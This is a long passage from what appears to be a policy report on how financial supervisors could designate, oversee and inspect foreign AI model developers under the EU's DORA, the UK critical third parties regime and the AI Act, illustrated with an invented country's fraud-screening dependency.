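The subsidiary gives the overseer a company in the EU that can receive its decisions, answer its questions and pay penalties. Without one, the overseer might have to ask an American court to collect an EU penalty, and the court might refuse. The overseer can also visit the subsidiary's offices without asking a foreign government for permission. The rule would change little for OpenAI, which already has an Irish company.

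However, the subsidiary need not run the service. The European Union expressly allowed providers to supply services from anywhere and did not require them to store or process data in the EU. An Irish office could have directors, lawyers and salespeople while the model, the engineers who maintain it and the records of its training remained in California. An overseer may demand those records from the provider but cannot find them by searching the Irish office. The subsidiary also could not keep the model running if the parent company withdrew it or the American government ordered the parent to stop supplying it.

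### Resilience, but not behaviour

DORA is well suited to addressing many of the failures that have already disrupted banks. An overseer can examine whether a provider tests its backups, how quickly it repairs security flaws and whether it tells banks promptly about serious incidents. After the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, an overseer could have asked the company how it would keep customer support working next time. An overseer can also examine how a provider helps customers leave, which matters when a developer retires a model.

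The regime is much less suited to judging a model's answers. Suppose again that fraudsters in the invented country describe their payments as rent and the foreign model clears them. The developer has met its promises on availability, no intruder has entered its systems and no subcontractor has failed, so even a thorough examination of its data centres would find nothing wrong.

DORA's list of subjects for the assessment does not mention accuracy, bias or whether a model gives consistent answers. It does include the quality of a provider's services, so an overseer could try to argue that a model that misses obvious fraud provides a poor service. But the item that mentions quality also lists security, availability, continuity and the ability to handle more work, and the other items concern matters such as physical security, risk management and audits. A developer would have a good case that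 the law covers whether the service works reliably and leaves customers to decide whether its answers suit their purpose.

Correcting a foundation model's behaviour also affects many people outside finance. An update that makes the model more likely to flag rent payments as suspicious might change how it handles a landlord's accounts or a tenant's request for advice. DORA requires the overseer to minimise disruption to a provider's customers outside finance, who are the great majority for a general-purpose model. The overseer would do better to recommend a separate version or setting for financial customers than a change to the model that everyone uses.

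In the case of the missed frauds, the overseer can ask whether the developer warns banks about known weaknesses and tells them when a new version behaves differently, but the banks still have to discover the rent trick themselves.

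## The UK regime and whether to designate AI developers

DORA does not apply in Britain, which has its own regime for suppliers that many financial firms share. A small country could copy this regime more easily than DORA, because one national government runs it. Parliament created it in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which amended the 2000 act of the same name. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, decides which suppliers to designate as "critical third parties", the British term for critical providers. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly.

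The three regulators oversee only a company's "systemic" services, those whose failure could harm the financial system. For example, they can question AWS about the computers it rents to banks but have no say over Amazon's retail business. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that designation is not authorisation, the licence a bank needs. Banks remain responsible for the suppliers they choose.

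### How the Treasury chooses suppliers

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury must consider how much the services matter to essential activities, regardless of who carries them out, and the number and type of financial firms the supplier serves.

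The guidance sets no numerical threshold like DORA's 10%, so the Treasury has more discretion. If the foreign model in the invented country stopped, 150,000 of the country's 10 million daily instant payments (1.5%) would wait or go through unchecked. That is too few to bring down a bank, but a week of such disruption could well shake people's confidence in the payment system. A test like the UK's might therefore catch a dependency that is too small to show up in an EU-wide count.

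The developer could object that it has contracts only with two vendors and none with any bank. DORA expressly counts reliance through subcontractors, but the Treasury's guidance does not discuss it. A country writing its own law would be wise to specify in the text whether such indirect reliance counts.

The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators, though it may designate a supplier without one. It writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond, and generally decides within another three months. It designates a supplier by making regulations, without a debate or vote in Parliament. It can remove the designation when the supplier no longer poses a systemic risk.

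The Treasury designates companies, not individual services. It tells each company by letter which services it considers material, and the regulators review that list from time to time. The regulators could therefore extend their oversight to a cloud company's AI service without a new designation. But a bank that sees its cloud company on the public list of designated companies cannot tell from that whether the oversight covers the AI service it uses.

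### What a designated company must do

The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a company only once the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains. The rules begin with six general duties, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated firms. A critical third party must:

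1. conduct its business with integrity;
2. conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence;
3. act prudently;
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems;
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively;
6. deal with the regulators openly and cooperatively, and tell them anything about itself that they would reasonably expect to know.

Most of this could appear in any large company's code of conduct. For a model developer, the duty to be open with the regulators would probably matter most. If the developer was about to retire a model that screens payments for several banks, the regulators would reasonably expect to be told before the public.

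More detailed requirements cover subcontractors, cyber security, changes to systems and the orderly end of a service. The company must also send the regulators a written interim self-assessment of its compliance within three months of designation, and a full one every year after that. The companies designated in July 2026 therefore had until mid-October for their interim assessments, and those designated in November have until about mid-February 2027.

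The company must regularly test whether it could keep disruption to each systemic service within a tolerable level in a severe but plausible scenario. For a cloud company, the scenario might be the loss of a whole region. A model developer might have to show what its financial customers would do if it had to withdraw a model on the day it found a security flaw.

The company must report a serious incident promptly, send updates as the situation changes and explain the causes once it has resolved the problem. The rules set no deadline in hours for the first report. They define an incident mainly as a serious disruption of the service or serious harm to customers' data. When fraudsters in the invented country disguised their payments as rent, the model kept answering on time and nobody tampered with any data, so the developer would probably have had nothing to report.

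The regulators can demand documents, commission expert reviews, open investigations and direct a company to do something or stop doing it. If the company breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly, attach conditions to its services for financial firms or forbid it to supply them, but they cannot fine it. That leaves a gap between public censure, which a company may be able to tolerate, and a ban, which would harm the banks immediately. The power to give directions partly fills this gap, provided the company obeys them.

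### The nine companies

The Treasury first used its designation power 18 months after the rules took effect. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists four companies designated from 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The Treasury described them as the largest cloud suppliers to British finance.

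On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the number of critical third parties to nine. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the government expects the total to stay small.

Form3 processes payments for banks, and Bottomline sells software and connections that banks and businesses use to send payments. The other three mostly serve investors and traders. BlackRock provides the Aladdin investment platform, Bloomberg provides market data and Broadridge processes securities trades. Form3 runs its service on several clouds, so the failure of one should not stop it, but a payment company that does this can still depend on a single model for its fraud checks.

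Two of the five, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., are American entities rather than British or European subsidiaries. The Treasury could presumably designate a Californian developer in the same way, although enforcing the rules there may be harder.

None of the nine is a stand-alone model developer, but the regulators can oversee part of the AI supply chain through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

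The regulators have yet to settle who pays for the oversight. They normally fund themselves through fees from the firms they regulate. A consultation open until 19 January 2027 asks how they should calculate and share out these costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). They have also asked designated companies, and others that think they are likely to be designated, for figures on their income from systemic services. An AI developer that responded would give them a useful measure of its business with financial firms.

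The type of fee could influence whether a developer stays in a small market. In the invented country, fraud checks earn the developer $584,000 a year. A flat fee of $500,000 would take most of that, whereas a fee of 2% of the income would come to less than $12,000 and would probably not cover the regulators' costs.

### How the British regime differs from DORA

| | UK regime | DORA |
|---|---|---|
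| Who decides | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' recommendation | The three European Supervisory Authorities |
| Speed | About six months for each case, at any time of year; first designations 18 months after the rules took effect | A yearly list; first designations ten months after the law took effect |
| Scope | Systemic services of any kind to UK financial firms; nine companies | Technology services to EU financial firms; 19 companies |
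| Sanctions | Censure, conditions or a ban on serving financial firms; no fines | Daily penalties for refusing to cooperate; public notices; orders to banks to stop using the provider |

The British regulators can make rules that bind a provider, while the EU's overseer under DORA recommends changes that the provider may decline. This makes the British regime stronger when a developer answers questions but changes nothing. DORA has the more usable sanction when a developer refuses to answer, because the EU can impose a daily penalty for withholding information and the British regulators cannot.

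A finance minister can designate a developer without waiting for the next year's registers, and answers to Parliament for the decision. But a government negotiating a trade deal with the United States could hesitate to designate an American developer for reasons unrelated to payments.

Several companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, are on both the British and EU lists. The two sets of authorities have agreed to share information about them, which should spare the companies some duplicate questions.

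### The Treasury Committee's demand

The argument about whether to designate AI developers began before the Treasury had designated anyone. The House of Commons Treasury Committee scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators. In September 2025 its chair wrote to AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to ask how designation would affect each company (Hillier, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*).

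Radmore reports in *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee* that the biggest companies expected designation and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller companies, and some that did not regard finance as their main business, did not expect designation. Meta said it had no strategy specific to finance, while Anthropic drew attention to Claude for Financial Services, a product that connects its model to financial firms' data suppliers.

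The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Hillier complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", Computer Weekly reported.

The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label in replies that the committee published in April. The Treasury was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). It also pointed out that regulated firms already had to manage the risks of the technology they used. It did not commit to designating an AI developer.

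The Bank gave the fullest answer in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if the failure of its services would endanger financial stability. The available evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, but Breeden expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

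The FCA replied that its rules on conduct, governance, controls and consumer protection already covered AI. The FCA also stressed its contact with firms and its schemes for testing AI (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). This is a fair answer to the charge of inaction, but it concerns the firms that use AI and leaves open who should question the company that makes the model.

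By early December the Treasury had done roughly half of what the committee asked. It had designated the big cloud companies well before the deadline, but no company whose main business is developing models. Hillier's position had softened by then. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Hillier responded to the July designations by saying that ministers might one day have to consider bringing individual AI companies into the regime as AI spreads through finance. The Treasury told the committee that it expected to designate more suppliers, but only a small number.

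### Why the Treasury might designate a developer

The regime exists for dependencies that no single bank can see or control, such as the invented country's reliance on one model for most of its fraud checks. In 2021 the Financial Policy Committee concluded that relying on a few suppliers for critical services could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. The committee was mainly concerned with cloud companies, but its reasoning applies equally to a model that several vendors have built into their products.

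Designation would also give the regulators a legal route to the developer that does not depend on the banks' bargaining power. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, but only with the developers' cooperation. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer from the Foreign Office on 3 December, describes continued testing and strong relationships with Anthropic and other developers. Both accounts can be true, since a company that cooperates voluntarily can make exceptions.

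Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has noticed the same weakness outside finance. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British law.

The government proposed another route in October 2026, when it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the plan, explains that a developer could come within the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model. Such a power might reach much further than the financial regime, but a cyber security law would not necessarily make a developer rehearse an outage with banks or warn them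 before retiring a model.

The length of the designation process is another reason to act early. If the regulators recommended a developer in June 2027, the Treasury would probably decide in December, and the interim self-assessment would arrive around March 2028. A vendor can move all its customers to a new model much faster than that. The independent Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, predicts that much of finance's critical infrastructure will run on AI by 2030. If the Bank is right that the risks could rise quickly, a Treasury that waits for a clear systemic dependence will still be working through the designation process when the risks are greatest.

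### Why it might wait

By law, the Treasury can designate a company only if it believes that a failure of the company's current services could threaten the financial system. The possibility that the company will become important later is not enough. In April, the Bank saw no systemic risk from the way financial firms used advanced AI. The 2026 survey gives mixed support for that view. Third parties supply more than half of the systems that firms consider highly material, but only 2% of respondents had agents with broad autonomy. Neither figure shows that a critical service would stop if one particular developer failed. A developer designated on that evidence might reasonably challenge the decision in court.

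Wide use is also weak evidence for designating a developer. Three-quarters of financial firms in the Cambridge survey named OpenAI as a supplier, but a bank that loses its writing assistant for a day can still process its customers' payments.

The designated cloud companies already offer many of the models that banks use. When a bank uses a model through AWS, an outage at the developer's own data centre does not necessarily affect the bank. The regulators can ask AWS about capacity, backups and incidents. They could also treat its AI service as systemic without asking the Treasury for another designation. This is a strong argument for relying on the cloud designations when banks buy models through a cloud, but it does not apply to banks that call the developer's API directly. Even the cloud's customers are not fully protected, because the developer may still decide when to retire a model.

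The regulators already oversee the payment suppliers on the list, so they can also ask Form3 or Bottomline which subcontractors its systemic services depend on and how it would manage without them. The answers could reveal that a supplier relies on a foundation model.

The harder objection to oversight is that the British rules, like DORA, are about whether a service keeps running, so a developer could pass every test while its model cleared the payments disguised as rent. The regulators might try to use the duty of skill, care and diligence against a developer that knew of the weakness and kept quiet, but that duty does not specify how suspicious a general-purpose model should be of a rent payment.

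Designation might even make banks less careful. The Treasury says that designating a company implies no judgement about the quality, security or reliability of its services. A bank's purchasing department may still treat an overseen supplier as safe, because people tend to trust anything associated with a government department.

Developers may also respond to new duties by holding back their products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found 7% of model releases were delayed or withheld in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures cover regulatory burdens of every kind, so they do not show what financial designation would add. A bank that uses a stable older version for fraud checks may not mind waiting for a new one. A small country should take the risk more seriously than Britain, because a developer loses less by leaving it.

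### What evidence would decide it

Most of the disagreement is about facts that the regulators could collect. The most important fact is how long a critical service would take to recover without the developer. In the invented country, suppose the two larger vendors can switch to another model in two hours. At the average rate, about 13,000 flagged payments would pile up, and the replacement could clear them once it was running. If the vendors needed ten days, the reviewers would fall behind by 150,000 payments a day, and 1.5 million would have waited or gone through unchecked. The developer screens the same four-fifths of flagged payments in both cases, but its failure looks like a threat to confidence in the financial system only in the second.

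The regulators also need to know how the vendors access the model. Suppose the largest vendor uses it through a designated cloud company and the second calls the developer's API. Oversight of the cloud company then covers the operation of the service for 90,000 flagged payments a day, but not for the other 70,000. If the second vendor moved to the same cloud, the case for designating the developer would weaken, although the developer could still withdraw the model from both vendors.

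A record of past failures would help show which firms most need supervision, but it would be a poor guide to rare events. Suppose the fraud checks were down for 20 hours last year, 12 because of the vendors' own faults, six because of the cloud and two because of the developer. Better oversight of the developer could have prevented at most a tenth of the lost time, so the vendors would deserve attention first. But a developer that has never withdrawn a model at short notice could still do so, and a single withdrawal could stop the checks for longer than all the ordinary faults together.

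Finally, the supervisor should find out what the developer will agree to voluntarily. If the developer accepts a contract requiring six months' notice before a model is retired, prompt incident reports and joint tests with the vendors, designation would add little beyond the power to enforce what the developer already does. If the developer refuses, the supervisor will know that contracts alone cannot protect the payment system.

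From 18 March 2027, new rules will require firms to report operational incidents and important third-party arrangements to British regulators. HSF Kramer expects the reports to help identify candidates for designation. They will help with AI only if firms name the model behind each critical service and the company that hosts it. If firms named only the vendor, regulators would see what the invented supervisor saw at first, three apparently separate suppliers.

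The invented country has a good case for designating the developer if its vendors would need days to replace the model and the developer refuses to give adequate notice. If the vendors could switch within hours, the country's supervisor would do better to designate the two larger ones, make them rehearse the switch and keep the developer under review. Neither choice would reveal the disguised rent payments, so the supervisor also has to test the model's answers.

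## Auditing and inspecting a provider in another country

What a supervisor can examine at a provider's foreign offices depends on the provider, the host government and what other authorities will share.

### From the legal power to the provider's door

Suppose the EU had designated the developer of the invented country's foreign model, and the lead overseer wanted to see how the developer checks new versions at its San Francisco head office. If the office were in the EU, the European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022) would allow the overseer to enter it.

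For an office outside the EU, Article 36 of DORA applies, which the European Union's *Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union* (2022) reproduces. The overseer may go abroad only if it cannot get what it needs from the provider's EU subsidiary or at premises in the EU. Four conditions then apply:

1. the overseer considers the inspection necessary to do its job fully and effectively;
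2. the inspection directly concerns services to EU financial firms;
3. the provider consents;
4. the overseer has notified the relevant authority in the host country, which has not objected.

The second condition would allow questions about the model that screens payments, but probably not about one the developer hasn't released yet. The third gives the provider a veto. The fourth depends on the host country having a relevant authority. No American agency licenses model developers, so the overseer might first have to find out whom to notify.

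The overseer also has fewer powers abroad. It can enter the premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to talk. Unlike in the EU, it cannot summon the provider's representatives, demand telephone and data traffic records, or seal offices and files.

If the developer or the host authority refuses, the overseer must work from the facts and documents it has. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) adds that the overseer must record what it could not check and take those gaps into account in its recommendations. Opposing an inspection inside the EU can lead to daily penalties, and national supervisors may eventually make banks end their contracts with the developer. But refusing a visit to San Francisco is probably not an offence, since DORA requires consent for the visit.

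The developer must still hand over documents. The overseer can send the EU subsidiary a formal demand for information about services to EU firms, wherever the company stores it. But the overseer loses the chance to compare the documents with what people do. For example, an inspector at the office might discover that one engineer can release a new version alone, even though the company's policy requires two to approve it.

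The European Supervisory Authorities expect the subsidiary to have staff who can retrieve technical information, managers who can make commitments on the company's behalf, and enough office space for an inspection team. Their guide is not legally binding, but if a developer followed it, the overseer would have less need to travel abroad for inspections.

### British powers over overseas companies

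British regulators can send questions directly to a foreign parent company. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets them require information from the other companies in a critical third party's group and from whoever controls it. The regulators could therefore question Amazon's American parent company, even though the Treasury designated a Luxembourg subsidiary. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains that the rules bind only the designated company.

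The regulators can also ask a court for a warrant to enter premises, but a British warrant has no force in California. If a company refuses to answer, the regulators can censure it or restrict its services to financial firms. The act allows a restriction only if the regulators are satisfied that it will not threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, so a restriction is hardest to impose on the provider that banks depend on most.

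British regulators had planned to make a foreign company without a British establishment nominate a legal person in Britain, but they now require only an address where they can deliver documents, according to JD Supra's *UK Regulators Publish Final Rules for Critical Third Parties*. This is cheaper for a developer than the EU subsidiary that DORA requires, but it leaves the regulators with no local office to inspect and perhaps no local assets to pursue.

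### The practical limits

Providers can limit what examiners see even where the law is clear. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon office in Virginia that April to examine its cloud business. An employee accompanied the examiners, who could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take the documents away. A foreign inspector should expect no better access than these American officials had when examining an American company under American law.

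One legitimate reason for a developer to be cautious about inspection is that it owes confidentiality to its other customers. Its logs may hold prompts from hospitals, law firms and rival banks alongside the payments an inspector wants to trace. The developer can separate out one bank's records if that bank agrees, but an inspector will find it harder to study an outage that affected everyone without seeing other customers' data. In Britain, a company that obeys a regulator's direction to reduce a threat to financial stability is immune from damages claims, but a court in another country might not recognise that immunity.

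The developer will also want to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with enough hardware could use to run a copy. A 2024 study by the research institute RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, and visitors with access to internal systems could add to the risk. An inspector rarely needs the weights, because examining billions of numbers would not explain why the model mistook a fraudulent payment for rent. The inspector can learn more from records of who has access to the weights and how the developer approves a new version.

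Data laws restrict which records inspectors can take back to their own country. Prompts about payments contain personal data, and EU law limits transfers of such data to countries without adequate protection. The US Stored Communications Act also restricts when some companies may give the contents of customers' communications to a foreign government. Inspectors can avoid part of this problem by collecting the records from the bank, which already has its own copies of what it sent to the provider.

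The shortage of specialists may limit inspections more than anything else. Suppose a national supervisor employs four people who understand large AI models, and each works 44 weeks a year, which gives 176 working weeks between them. If an inspection occupies three of them for six weeks, including preparation and the report, it takes 18 working weeks. Nine inspections a year would take 162, leaving 14 for all their other work.

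### Could an inspection need an export licence?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models. Anthropic said the order applied to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The department has since withdrawn the order. A foreign supervisor's inspectors are normally foreign nationals, so a similar order could affect inspections.

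Under American "deemed export" rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the export rules already covered electronic transmissions of non-public technical data. In June, the department applied them for the first time to a model that customers reach through an API. It evidently thought the restrictions covered deemed exports, because its withdrawal statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly lifts the licence requirement for them.

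Lawyers differ on how secure the legal basis was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests that the export rules may fit poorly. It points out that in May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden administration rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

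The published analyses mainly cover customers and employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), for example, advises companies to check whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could reach a restricted model, even indirectly, but does not discuss inspectors. The conclusions about inspectors below are therefore inference and not settled law.

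Whether an inspector needs a licence probably depends on what they see. Contracts, outage records and continuity plans contain little technology, so an inspector could almost certainly read them without one. Unpublished details of how the developer trained the model are closer to the technical data that the rules cover, but even these can usually go to most countries without a licence unless a specific control applies. An inspector who uses a restricted model is the most clearly covered, because the June order on its face applied to any foreign national.

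A foreign inspector who uses a developer's internal model could extract controlled technical data from it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that foreign employees could do this with internal models, which are typically more capable and less restricted than the public versions. The article recommends that developers adopt technology control plans, under which they screen staff and isolate the few cases that need a licence. Developers could extend these plans to inspectors.

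Sending an American auditor would solve only part of the problem, because emailing a technical report to a foreign supervisor could count as an export. In June, even an American auditor could not have used the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled them for everyone because it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

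A supervisor might also get no warning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the most likely legal basis for the June order as a power to tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. The government does not publish such letters. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, so there is little precedent. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners". A supervisor could ask now, through its government, whether a future exemption might include financial authorities.

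### What the substitutes can establish

Most supervisors will rarely inspect a foreign developer themselves. They can rely on other people's examinations, provided they know what each examination covered.

| Substitute | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate or auditor's report | Whether controls within a stated scope met a standard | Anything outside that scope, including most questions about the model's answers |
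| Pooled audit by several banks | Whether the controls the banks asked about exist and work | Each bank's own settings and whatever the provider would not show |
| Appointed outside expert | An answer to a question the supervisor wrote | Evidence that a foreign company withholds |
| Another authority's findings | What examiners with legal powers discovered | Services and model versions that the other authority did not examine |

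The date and scope of a certificate matter as much as its name. For SOC 2, a common security report, an accountant examines a company's controls. A "type 1" report covers their design on one date, while a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A supervisor should check that the report covers the service its banks use and that the period is recent. Even a report with no problems is not evidence that the model recognises fraud.

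Banks can ask a provider more specific questions if they share the work of auditing it. European banks and insurers have audited cloud companies together since the late 2010s through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which the German stock exchange company Deutsche Börse helped to start. In 2020 the group audited Google Cloud remotely because of the pandemic. Remote audits would suit a small country, whose banks could not easily send staff abroad, but the auditors see only what the provider shows them on screen. The members also have to agree on the questions, so a concern that affects only one bank may get little time.

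An audit of the provider can miss faults on the customer's side. In 2019 an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall in the cloud systems of Capital One, an American bank, and obtained data on about 106 million people. AWS supplied the cloud, but the bank had configured the firewall. Similarly, an auditor could approve a model developer's controls while a fraud-screening vendor sent the model badly written instructions. The supervisor needs to examine the vendors as well, and in the invented country they are much easier to reach.

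British regulators can commission a "skilled person", an outside expert who investigates a particular question and reports back. They can appoint the expert themselves or order the company to do so. The FCA Handbook's *CTPS 13.2 The FCA’s power* (2025) says the order can also go to another company in the provider's group or to whoever controls the provider. The expert could be an American firm that already understands the technology and works near the developer's office. For a supervisor with four specialists, this is probably the best substitute for its own inspection when it has one important question, such as whether the developer knew that its model accepted payments disguised as rent. But the expert depends on the company's cooperation, and a supervisor that lacks specialists may also struggle to judge the report.

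Some supervisors have negotiated access instead. In the early 2010s, the Dutch central bank reached agreements with Microsoft and AWS that secured its right to examine their cloud services for Dutch financial firms. This shows that a single national supervisor can get such terms from an American company, although the Netherlands is larger than most countries without a leading AI developer. The cloud companies had good reason to agree because they were trying to win their first large banks as customers, and the regulator might otherwise have kept those banks away. An AI developer that wants to enter the financial market may agree for the same reason.

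### The agreement between the EU and Britain

The *Memorandum of Understanding* that the European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial authorities signed on 14 January 2026 covers inspections as well as information sharing. If the EU authorities want to inspect a site in Britain, they should give six weeks' notice, or at least three if urgent. If the company is a designated provider in both places and the British regulators do not respond within 15 working days, the EU authorities may assume they do not object. The company must still consent.

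Six weeks between announcing a visit and arriving is a long time when the model may soon be retired. If a developer gave 60 days' notice of a model's retirement on the day the EU authorities announced their visit, the inspectors would arrive 18 days before the retirement date.

The procedure is less certain for a company that only the EU has designated. The British financial regulators cannot give the non-objection that DORA requires for such a company, and their silence does not count as one. They will try to find another British authority that can give it, or say that none exists.

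British inspections in the EU matter in practice because three of the first four companies the Treasury designated are based in Ireland or Luxembourg. According to Out-Law News' *DORA and UK inspection powers differ, EU-UK agreement highlights*, the EU-UK agreement does not require the company's consent for such visits. The European authorities put the British regulators in touch with national regulators, such as BaFin in Germany, and the British must then arrange the visit with them. It is still unclear whether anyone could lawfully force entry if a company refused.

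The agreement's promise of help with uncooperative companies covers only those with headquarters in the EU or the UK, which excludes the US-based Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Either side may also refuse a request that would break its laws, be too burdensome or go against the public interest. The agreement creates no legal obligations, and either side can end it on 30 days' notice, according to a summary on Mondaq.

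Sharing information is probably the more useful part. The authorities promise to tell each other about emergencies at a provider, formal investigations and penalties. They must normally keep what they receive confidential and ask the other side before sharing sensitive material with anyone outside an agreed list. An EU finding shared with the Bank of England would therefore not automatically be available to a third country.

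### American examinations and supervisory colleges

American agencies are best placed to examine an American developer. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, the federal banking agencies can examine services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises, without first designating the supplier. The act covers bookkeeping, statistical and similar work, and the Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon shows that the agencies can examine a modern cloud company.

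The agencies' power to examine a developer that only supplies a bank's vendor is less certain. The act covers services that a bank has others perform "by contract or otherwise", which gives the agencies an argument for examining the vendor's suppliers too. But they examine suppliers to protect American banks, so if the two vendors in the invented country have no American customers, an American examiner has no reason to look at how they use the model.

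The agencies do not publish their examination reports, but they share them with American banks that use the supplier. American law also allows them to give supervisory information to a foreign bank supervisor if doing so serves a supervisory purpose and does not harm American interests, and if the recipient keeps the information confidential. A small country can request this information, but the agencies are not required to provide it.

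A supervisory college brings together the authorities that oversee the different parts of one international bank. Its members share findings and can divide up the work. The Bank of England mentions that authorities could also use colleges to exchange information about critical third parties.

The oversight of SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, is a working precedent for supervising a technology supplier jointly. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight together with other large central banks, and a wider forum includes central banks from more countries. Belgium has authority over SWIFT because the company is based there. A college for an American model developer would need an American authority to lead it, and the US government might not want to share control over a strategically important company. A college led by the EU or Britain would be easier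 to set up, but it could use only EU or British powers.

### The AI Act's powers over model developers

A separate EU law, the AI Act of 2024, directly regulates foundation models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models". Their developers must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties.

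Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The provisions on models do not allow it to enter a developer's offices, but that would be less useful than access to the model for studying how the model behaves.

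The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical provider with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is almost €1.1 billion, about six times its maximum DORA penalty for refusing to cooperate.

The Commission can use these powers only to check compliance with the AI Act or to investigate "systemic" risks, which the act defines as large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model's failure to catch one kind of fraud in one country's payments would be unlikely to qualify as systemic, but the same failure across the EU might.

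It is also doubtful whether financial supervisors could see the results, because the act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. However, if an authority investigating a "high-risk" AI system cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. For many of the systems banks use, that authority is the financial supervisor.

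This route would help a supervisor examining credit scores, because the act classifies the scoring of individuals as high-risk. But the act expressly excludes fraud detection from that category, so if the invented country were in the EU, its supervisor could not use the route to ask about the rent payments. The act does not clearly entitle the supervisor to that information, so it would depend on the Commission's willingness to share. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that adequately protects it.

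### What a small country can get from findings made elsewhere

A small country should start with its own confidentiality law. The European Banking Authority's *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) explains that the EU authorities had to establish that British confidentiality rules were equivalent to the EU's before they could share information with Britain. A country whose freedom of information law might force the supervisor to publish a provider's security report is unlikely to meet that standard. Its parliament can change the law without the cooperation of any foreign company.

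A small country may also benefit from designating companies that a larger authority has already designated. Under the agreement between the EU and Britain, the authorities promise their best efforts to share important information about companies that both have designated, but say only that they may share it for other companies. A small country that negotiated a similar agreement would probably get more information about companies that both sides had designated.

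The invented country's supervisor would also need something to offer in return. It knows that two apparently separate vendors send 160,000 payments a day to one model, because it asked every bank and vendor. A larger authority that supervises thousands of firms may not have traced their dependencies that far. If the same vendors sell their software in the EU, the information could be valuable there.

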